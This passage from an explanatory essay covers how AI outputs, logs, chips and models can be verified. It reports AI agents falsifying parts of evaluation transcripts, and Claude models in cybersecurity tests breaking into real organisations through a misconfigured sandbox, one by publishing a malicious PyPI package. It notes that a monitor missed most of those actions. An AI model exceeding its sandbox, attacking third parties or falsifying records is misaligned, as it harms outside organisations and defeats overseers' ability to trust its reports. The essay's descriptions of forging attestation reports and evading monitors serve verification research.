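If a platform deletes the manifest but leaves the picture data alone, the hash stored in a manifest recovered through a watermark will still match. If the platform also resizes the picture, the hash won't match, and under the study's rules confidence falls to low. The watermark could still lead a reader from the flood photograph to the newspaper's record, but it couldn't prove that nobody had altered the picture in between. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms explore adding their own manifests when they transform a picture.

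The study also describes *reversal attacks*, which make real pictures look artificial or artificial ones look real. To discredit the flood photograph, an attacker could open it in an AI editor and use the "fill" tool on a patch of sky. The editor would correctly record that AI had modified part of the picture, but a crude checker would label the whole photograph "AI-generated or modified". The attacker could then cite the label as proof that the flood never happened, even though every component had worked as designed. The study's remedy is to show readers where the edit was, with a small copy of the original, so that they can see it was trivial. To make an AI image look real, an attacker could strip its marks and use a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. This works until somebody reports the theft and the checkers update their lists.

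Because of such attacks, Young and colleagues advise the makers of checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. I think this is right for a label that millions of people will see for a second or two, but the tool would then show nothing for most pictures.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, which makes its preference for C2PA manifests unsurprising and its frank account of their weaknesses more credible. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* noted it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

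### Whom the law obliges

Until 2026, most of this depended on voluntary promises. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duties take effect. They also require organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to label them clearly.

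The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026, after drafts in December and March. It is voluntary and gives companies a practical way to meet the legal duties. The law firm Freshfields found in *The final Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that the final version dropped some of the first draft's prescriptions but went into more detail on technical requirements and labels.

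The code only encourages platforms to preserve the markings on uploaded files, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. It also refers to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, but that duty is broader than keeping a particular record. An AI provider could therefore comply fully with Article 50 and still have its records removed when files are uploaded. Slaughter and May expects difficult questions about who is liable if somebody strips the marking from a deepfake and spreads it.

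California's AI Transparency Act deals with platforms directly. Young and colleagues set out its timetable as of January 2026:

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in AI content, offer users a visible one, and give the public a tool that detects content from their systems |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect records that follow a widely adopted standard, keep them where technically feasible, and let users inspect them |
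| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Offer users the option of a hidden record in what they capture |

The platform duty addresses the failure that the Post found, and it should be fairly easy to enforce, since a regulator can upload test files just as a journalist can. Indicator ran both of its audits before these duties began, so the results provide a baseline for measuring any improvement.

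A legal duty can make an indifferent platform preserve content records, but only those that reach it. It doesn't help with a video that somebody saved without its record, or an image from an open model that never had one. The duty could also spread false information. Young and colleagues warn that a duty to display any data in a widely adopted format may cover older camera metadata, which is unsigned and which anyone can edit. A platform obeying the law could then display a photograph of an old flood with today's date. They also consider it technically infeasible to meet the California act's standard that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

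### A tool for honest publishers

Defenders of C2PA can reply that much of this criticism judges the system by a purpose it never had. C2PA describes Content Credentials as opt-in and "not a cure-all for misinformation". They let a newspaper prove that a picture came from it and that nobody has changed the picture since. Someone can remove the newspaper's record, but can't put the newspaper's signature on a different picture without its key. By this standard, C2PA has not failed just because unsigned deepfakes are easy to make.

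This is a good answer to the complaint that liars won't sign their work. It is a weaker answer to the upload tests, because a platform that strips every record also strips the honest newspaper's. It also doesn't help with Nikon, whose customers were paying for the kind of proof the defenders describe. And technology companies invited the broader test themselves when, according to the Post, they offered marking to governments as part of their response to demands for safeguards against deepfakes.

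The modest purpose also depends on readers not treating a missing record as a sign of deceit. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that the standard isn't meant to create a two-tier system. Young and colleagues expect that readers may grow more sceptical of unsigned pictures as signed ones become common. Witnesses who film an atrocity on whatever phone they have would be among those who lose most from that scepticism.

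## Logs kept by the developer

Watermarks and Content Credentials accompany a model's output, so they provide no evidence of work that never leaves the company or of what an AI agent did to reach its answer. The main evidence of both is in the developer's own logs.

A developer can record every prompt and reply, with the time and the model version. For an agent, it can also record each command the agent ran and the output. For a training run, it can record the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and a hash of the weights at regular intervals, which is enough for somebody to re-run part of the training later and compare the results. It can also log each time a person or program reads or copies the weights, which investigators would want to know after a theft. A list of actions alone often won't explain why something went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that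 developers keep activity logs for investigators, along with documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used.

### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The developer controls the disk, so it can edit an ordinary log at any time. A hash chain, in which each entry stores a hash of the previous one, makes this only slightly harder. If the developer changes entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches, but the developer can recompute every hash from there onwards and produce a chain as consistent as the original. The chain constrains the developer only once somebody else holds a copy of the latest hash. Even then, checking one old entry requires a hash for every entry after it, which could be 32 gigabytes in a log of a billion entries with 32-byte hashes.

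A *Merkle tree* reduces this to almost nothing. A program hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash, the *root*, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. Suppose the log has eight entries and the developer wants to prove that entry 3 is one of them. It hands over four things:

- entry 3 itself
- the hash of entry 4
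- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
- the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

The verifier hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the outcome with the root the developer published earlier. A log of eight entries needs three hashes because 8 is 2³. A log of N entries needs about log₂ N hashes, so doubling the log adds only one. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

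The other entries stay confidential as long as the developer mixes some random data into each one before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short entry and test the guess against the hash. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

The developer could still keep two logs, and give one root to a regulator and another to a customer. The usual remedy is outside *witnesses*, who sign a new root only if it extends the last one they signed. Anyone checking an entry then accepts only a root that enough witnesses have signed. Witnesses see only hashes, so a university or even a competitor could do the job. A developer that publishes a root only once a day also has up to a day to rewrite an entry before anyone outside could tell.

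### Why nobody leaves a certificate out

The web has had logs of this kind for years. Like C2PA's cameras, websites have certificates in which a certification authority vouches for their keys. In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to intercept the connections of Google users in Iran. Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month. The full number of false certificates may never be known, because the company didn't have records of them all.

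Laurie and others at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs and gets back signed receipts, which the website shows to the browser. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from at least two logs, or three if the certificate lasts longer than 180 days, and at least two organisations must run those logs. If the receipts are missing, Chrome rejects the certificate.

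Under the policy, issuing an unlogged certificate is explicitly not a violation. A rule against it is hardly necessary, since a certificate that Chrome rejects is of little use to an honest website or an attacker. An attacker who logs a false certificate risks discovery by the domain's owner. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* gives the example of MIT searching the logs for every certificate issued for mit.edu. MIT knows which certificates it requested, so the log operators don't have to judge whether a certificate is genuine.

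The scheme involved compromises. Certificate authorities refused to wait while a log's copies synchronised, so a receipt is only a promise to add the certificate within a set time. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule if its list of approved logs is more than 70 days out of date. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that would close the first gap by building the public log into the certificate itself. Google (2026) says it is impossible to issue such a certificate without entering it in a public tree.

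### Who could refuse unlogged AI work?

An AI developer would need a similar reason to keep its logs complete, and outsiders could supply one for some of its work. Customers' software could reject any reply that came without a receipt from a log, and customers could check from time to time that the log contained their own conversations. A cloud company could refuse to start a large training job that its client had not logged. A regulator could disregard any safety test unless the developer had logged the start of the test before running it. This would make it harder to run a test ten times and publish only the best result, although the developer could still do unlogged practice runs.

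None of this would work well for a secret in-house model. A false certificate is useless until someone else's browser accepts it, but a developer can benefit from a model that no outsider ever sees. The refusal would have to come from whoever controls something the hidden work needs, such as the chips.

Confidentiality also makes a developer's logs harder to check than public certificates, which anyone can search for suspicious entries. A developer would keep prompts and research logs private and publish only their hashes. A customer could recognise a false record of their own conversation, but nobody outside the company could recognise a worrying entry about its internal work without permission to read it.

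Even a perfectly run log has the limits that Zhao and Dai and colleagues found in hash chains. If witnesses signed a root at noon, the entries beneath it have not changed since, but they may have been false or incomplete from the start. False entries are a practical problem with AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents at OpenAI had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

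### What the law makes developers record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed both duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Neither duty would normally cover a developer's in-house research and testing. Since August 2025, Article 55 has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

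The American laws require developers to report incidents but let them decide what to log. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

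California's narrow definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, plus cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which gives developers a reason not to search thoroughly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, wants companies to go further. According to The Decoder, it has called on them to systematically log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and to investigate the most serious ones in depth.

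None of these laws requires a log to be tamper-evident.

### Four break-ins in Anthropic's records

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day. In each, Claude was told to hack a fictional target and that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration in a test environment built by a supplier, Irregular, left Claude with access, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

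Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's transcripts, these break-ins might never have been discovered. But the transcripts did not expose them at the time, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

The records were detailed enough to reconstruct the worst case almost step by step. Over nearly 1,900 actions, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

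Anthropic's researchers also used the records to run experiments. They restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, changed the evidence it was given and watched what it did. They also took the responses the model had received from the systems it was attacking and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the responses as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

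Results like these led Anthropic to change its explanation of the incidents. In July, the company thought they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The transcripts of the three break-ins were the same in both months. An unaltered record of a model's reasoning is much better evidence of what the model wrote than of why it acted.

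A model's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads the log. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

The first search had also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic's staff found in August while preparing material for an independent review by METR. The set recorded a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August the record was more than six months old, so a company that kept such logs only for Article 19's minimum period could already have deleted it. The outside request was useful even before METR had investigated anything, because it made Anthropic recheck its own files. Similarly, according to METR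 (2026), OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after outside investigators pointed out gaps.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company reported that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

When Anthropic published these findings, outsiders had to take most of them on trust. It released the transcript of the PyPI attack but had said in July that it couldn't yet release others, to protect the organisations affected. Readers can compare Anthropic's account of that attack with the transcript, but they can't tell from the transcript whether anything is missing from it. They also can't check whether the 481 million transcripts included everything relevant, or whether Claude missed anything in the 9.2 million.

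Other organisations' records could settle a few points. For example, Anthropic's September assessment first said that PyPI had removed the malicious package after about 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour. PyPI should be able to confirm the corrected figure from its logs. But only Anthropic has a record of the reasoning text the model generated between actions.

With a root published every day since January, METR could have checked that the transcripts it received had not changed since then. It could also have asked for entries by number, so that Anthropic couldn't choose the sample. But random sampling would have been a very poor way to find the break-ins, which involved seven runs. Even a sample of a million of the 481 million transcripts would have had only about a 1.4% chance of including one. To find them, METR would have had to search the whole collection, as Anthropic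 did, which requires far more access than a Merkle proof.

In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement also lets employees share confidential information, so METR can at least ask them about anything missing from the logs.

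## Chips that report what they run and where they are

Anthropic's software wrote the transcripts that METR received, so even with a tamper-evident log, outsiders would still have had to trust Anthropic about what went into it. *Remote attestation* moves part of the recording into hardware that the developer did not make. A processor measures the software loaded on it and signs a report of the result with a key that the machine's owner should not be able to access.

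The key and the software sit in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the processor with encrypted memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. Chip makers sell these mainly to companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and don't want the provider to see their data. Intel has two versions, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines (computers simulated in software). AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, added a version to its H100 and the later Blackwell generation.

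### From a key in the silicon to a signed report

Nvidia has published few details of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from patents, open-source code and the traffic between an H100 and its drivers. Attestation works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
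2. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It also *measures* the firmware and settings, which means hashing them. It then mixes the burned-in secret with some of these measurements to produce an *attestation key*, so different firmware would give a different key.
3. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
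4. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes that the correct firmware should produce.

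*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the nonce prevents replay. Without it, the owner could save one good report, change the software, and keep sending the old report.

According to Nvidia, if every check succeeds, the verifier has proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. This proof isn't evidence about an AI model. The H100 works in this mode only alongside a protected virtual machine on the server's Intel or AMD processor, and the processor signs its own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on a Blackwell system, the verifier checks both reports, and that the processor's report covers the software loaded at launch. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes how an open-source program in the virtual machine can hash the model's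 weights as it loads them and add the hash to the report. The verifier can read the program's code, so it has good reason to believe the hash.

This is about the best built-in evidence the developer in the running example can offer for the identity claim. A regulator can send a nonce to a machine that serves customers and check that the machine has loaded the weights the testers hashed.

Running the test itself in a trusted environment can give the result claim similar support. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions to the score. A second statement links a customer's prompt and the model's answer to the same model and score. The process hides the weights from the testers and the questions from the developer. The prototype ran a small, compressed Llama model on ordinary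 processors, where 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the protection and $2.61 without it, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not using an AI chip, and Schnabl and colleagues think a production version could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

A matching hash doesn't show what the code or the weights will do. If the code is secret, Imamura writes, the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running". *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) also distinguishes proving which code was loaded from proving that it is correct. Imamura proposes running auditing tools on the secret code inside a trusted environment and publishing their results with the code's hash. So far this is a small prototype that ran a security scanner on a Python script. The developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises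 verifiers to specify which audits they want.

Chips that don't report are a bigger gap. Suppose the developer owns 100,000 AI chips and presents good reports from 70,000 of them. The other 30,000 may be switched off, busy with routine research, or running the stronger, untested model. The verifier can't ask about them unless it knows they exist, so it needs a list of chips from somebody other than the developer, such as the manufacturer.

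### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments. Each requires physical access to a server, and the equipment is cheap.

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the first, WireTap, extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX. Battering RAM gave access to protected data on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, said the hardware cost less than 50 euros. Both attacks worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory. The most serious attack followed in October. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) described in *TEE.fail* how they broke the protections of recent Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000.

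| Attack | Equipment | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Attestation key from Intel SGX | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel SGX and TDX; other secret keys from AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |

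Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from Intel machines that the official checks rated as fully up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. With a forged Intel report and a report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer, they also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They didn't need to extract a key from an Nvidia chip. Gu and colleagues had warned that anyone who compromises the virtual machine on the server's processor effectively undermines the protection of the AI chip as well. A developer who could do the same could make a machine appear to be running the tested weights while it ran others.

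Neither company promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which thanks the first author of Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can fix its current processors, because the weakness is in the hardware that encrypts the memory.

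This position is defensible for the customers the chip makers had in mind. A bank that rents a cloud server worries about hackers and the cloud company's software, but *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the bank still trusts the company not to attack the hardware. The company owns and guards the building, and it would lose a lot of business if customers caught it tampering.

When a regulator checks an AI developer that runs its own data centre, the developer is the kind of attacker that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. It has the machines, skilled staff and plenty of time, and $1,000 is a tiny fraction of the price of one AI server. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM can leave no trace. Chuang and colleagues could use a key from one server to sign false reports on any other, so the expense doesn't grow with the size of the fraud. A verifier that tracked the identity of each processor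 might notice thousands of reports from the same one, but the developer could respond by extracting more keys.

I would therefore give little weight to a report from a machine in the developer's own building as evidence that the developer isn't deliberately cheating. It is better evidence that the developer hasn't made a mistake, such as accidentally deploying the wrong version of a model, an example Schnabl and colleagues give. Such reports would also make tampering harder for an employee who can change the software but can't physically reach the servers.

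Imamura recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, host the machines. That would help, but neutral providers may be hard to find among the largest. Google sells cloud computing and develops its own models, while Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic.

Some of the attacks published in 2026 don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD servers using only software. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls a server's software could extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. A verifier would normally respond to a security flaw by rejecting reports from old firmware, but with this secret the attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including the newest.

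Vendors do patch flaws that an update can fix. In December 2025, AMD released mitigations for one physical attack, although it still considered that attack out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The Hacker News reported that AMD had issued fixes dated 12 August 2026 for two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, with further firmware due to reach server makers in November and December. But on 14 September it reported another attack, DDRop, on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

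In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Chuang and colleagues trace the weaker encryption on servers to the decision to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. AI models need a lot of memory, so returning to the older design is unattractive.

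As a stopgap, Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each processor it keeps in a guarded building. The verifier then checks that the attestation report comes from a processor on that list, which adds about five milliseconds. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a similar signed statement of who owns an Intel machine. These certificates help a customer distinguish a server in a well-run data centre from one in a stranger's garage, but they don't protect against the data centre's owner. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

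### Locating a chip by signal delay

A regulator that wants a complete list of a developer's chips also needs to know whether they are still where the developer said they were. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips and worry about smuggling need to know this too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check this remotely, in which servers at known places around the world send a chip a message and time the response.

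Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The question has to reach the chip and the answer has to come back, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that the chip is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

away. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

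Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Frankfurt, but has moved it to Shanghai, about 8,800 kilometres away. A server in Frankfurt would have to wait at least 88 milliseconds for the chip's answer over fibre. If the chip were in Frankfurt, the answer might take 2 milliseconds, which would put it within 200 kilometres.

A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is near, because the owner can't make the answer travel faster than light. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the owner can delay it. Even an honest owner's chip will look further away than it is, since cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. If the chip spends a millisecond signing its answer, the radius within which it could be grows by another 100 kilometres.

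How accurate the check must be depends on the border. A circle with a 1,000-kilometre radius around Singapore contains no part of mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a response in under about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip had not crossed it. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. The radius for a 10-millisecond response would then be 1,500 kilometres instead of 1,000.

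The chip must sign each answer, and each question must contain a fresh nonce. Otherwise, the company could have an ordinary computer in Frankfurt answer for the chip in Shanghai. If only the chip can sign, the computer would have to forward the question to Shanghai and wait for the reply, and the delay would reveal the distance. But if the company extracts the chip's key and copies it to the computer, the computer can sign the answers itself. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security problem. The verifier must also trust whoever runs the timing servers, since a dishonest operator could report a shorter delay.

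Location checks are an awkward remedy for the attacks of 2025. Chuang and colleagues report that some services which relied on trusted hardware have started to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only listed processors. Signal delay alone can show whether a chip is in Frankfurt or Shanghai, but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or a workshop across the street. It also relies on a key in the chip staying secret, which the attacks put in doubt.

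If a chip stops responding to remote location checks, it may be broken, unplugged or in another country, and someone has to visit to find out. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now, without waiting for more secure hardware, if states let them into the data centres. A state might find remote checks easier to accept, because the checks themselves require no visit and may reveal only a chip's rough location. Both methods work only for chips that have already been listed.

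### An American root of trust

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. As introduced, the bill directed the Commerce Department to require a location-verification mechanism on advanced AI chips before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to report credible signs that somebody had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

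The Chinese government treated such proposals as a security threat. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features, and statements by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied having one in its chips.

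A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected both backdoors and *kill switches*, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, in a blog post. He argued that a kill switch built into the hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He accepted tools that let a customer find or wipe a lost phone, because the customer chooses to use them. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional monitoring software for data centres that can report where chips are. Reuters reported that the software would estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

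Reber's objection is much stronger against kill switches than against location checks. A chip can sign a nonce for a location check without accepting any command that would shut it down. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to blur the difference, because foreign customers may avoid chips that report to an American company. But making the software optional removes most of its value as verification, because smugglers won't install it, even if data centres with nothing to hide may. Baker and colleagues suggest a better incentive. If governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more chips.

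Nvidia's denial may well be true, but China can't easily check it. Gu and colleagues switched on an H100's protected mode and scanned its control registers, the small storage locations that hold the chip's settings. Most returned only zeros, but 1,042 returned other values to the host computer. Nvidia has not published a full description of what these registers do, and Gu and colleagues called on it to explain them. The registers may be harmless, since the host needs some access to manage the chip. Nvidia also signs the firmware, so a chip without a tracking function today could receive one in an update.

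Attestation can't settle this dispute, because Nvidia controls almost every reference point. It issues the root certificate, runs the service that reports revoked certificates and, by its own account, maintains the central store of reference values. If Nvidia signed firmware with a backdoor and published the matching hash, every check would succeed. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists the equivalent assumptions for AMD's processors, including that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon and keeps its root keys safe. An American regulator checking an American developer can probably accept these assumptions. The Chinese government has obvious reasons not to, and the US government would have the same problem with reports signed by a Chinese chip.

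Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same test on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which report to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but the model weights and test questions then pass through every vendor's chips, and one compromised chip could leak them. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this approach. They want researchers to develop openly vetted security designs and ways to check a scanned chip against its published design. Other proposals use cryptographic proofs of the computation, or monitoring devices outside the chip that both sides have examined, so that no one has to trust the chip maker.

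## Proving which model answered

A company that sells access to a language model can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this *model substitution*. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, or a *quantised* copy of the right one, with its weights rounded to take up less memory. A provider may also reroute requests because the right model is overloaded. Many customers buy through resellers or routing services, so even an honest developer can't promise them that its model wrote the reply.

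An attesting chip can report which weights it has loaded, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and whoever guards the machine. A cryptographic proof removes the need for that trust, but the provider still has to produce it. A statistical test of the replies can be run without the provider's help.

### From the weights to a proof

The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the weights. It can't later find different weights that fit the same fingerprint, and random data mixed in beforehand keeps the fingerprint from revealing anything about them. A *zero-knowledge proof* then convinces the verifier that a statement about the committed weights is true without disclosing the weights. Here the statement is roughly that these weights, given this prompt, produce this text. The provider proves it in five steps:

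1. It runs the model on the prompt and saves every intermediate result. Together these results form the *trace*.
2. It expresses the model's calculation as equations that hold only if every step in the trace is right and the weights match the commitment.
3. It fits polynomials through the numbers in the trace, computes many more points on them, and fixes all the points with a Merkle tree.
4. A hash of the tree's root selects random points, and the provider reveals the values there so that the verifier can test the equations.
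5. Random numbers that the provider added earlier stop the revealed values from giving away the weights.

A few random points are enough because an error in a polynomial changes its value almost everywhere. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is one million and there are 2⁶⁴ points to choose from, a false polynomial passes a random check at most about once in 18 trillion attempts. If the verifier instead re-checked random steps of the calculation, it would probably miss a single false step among billions.

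### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype of such a system, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds, or 21 with a single thread. Preparing the commitment took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

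Proving an answer with FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The comparison is with *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads text, according to the Chinese report 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. Writing a token usually takes more GPU time than reading one, so the ratio could be lower for a long reply. Even so, this is rapid progress, since the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, although on different hardware (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

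FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second only when it proves 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives about 17 tokens a second for a single request, a wait of about a minute. FlashProve therefore lets the provider send the reply first and prove it later, so a customer may act on a forged reply before the proof is due.

Each proof also covers rather little. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, explains that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks only the next token. It checks whether this token was the model's top-scoring choice, as it always is under *greedy decoding*. Commercial chatbots usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities instead, and FlashProve can't verify that draw. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, and 孙 reports that this added no measurable proving time, but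 it applies a looser criterion than greedy choice. If the provider cuts a reply short, it still passes as a shorter reply.

Another limit is that the proof needs exact whole numbers, whereas providers run their models in floating point, where rounding can differ from one run to the next. FlashProve therefore proves an integer version of the model. Solberg reports that this version's top choice of token differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences were independent, then even at the lower rate the two versions would agree on every token in fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies (0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009). The provider must either serve the integer version or accept a looser check.

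Solberg's system, Sable, covers every token in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random draws and where the reply stops. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

### What the machine-checked verifier adds

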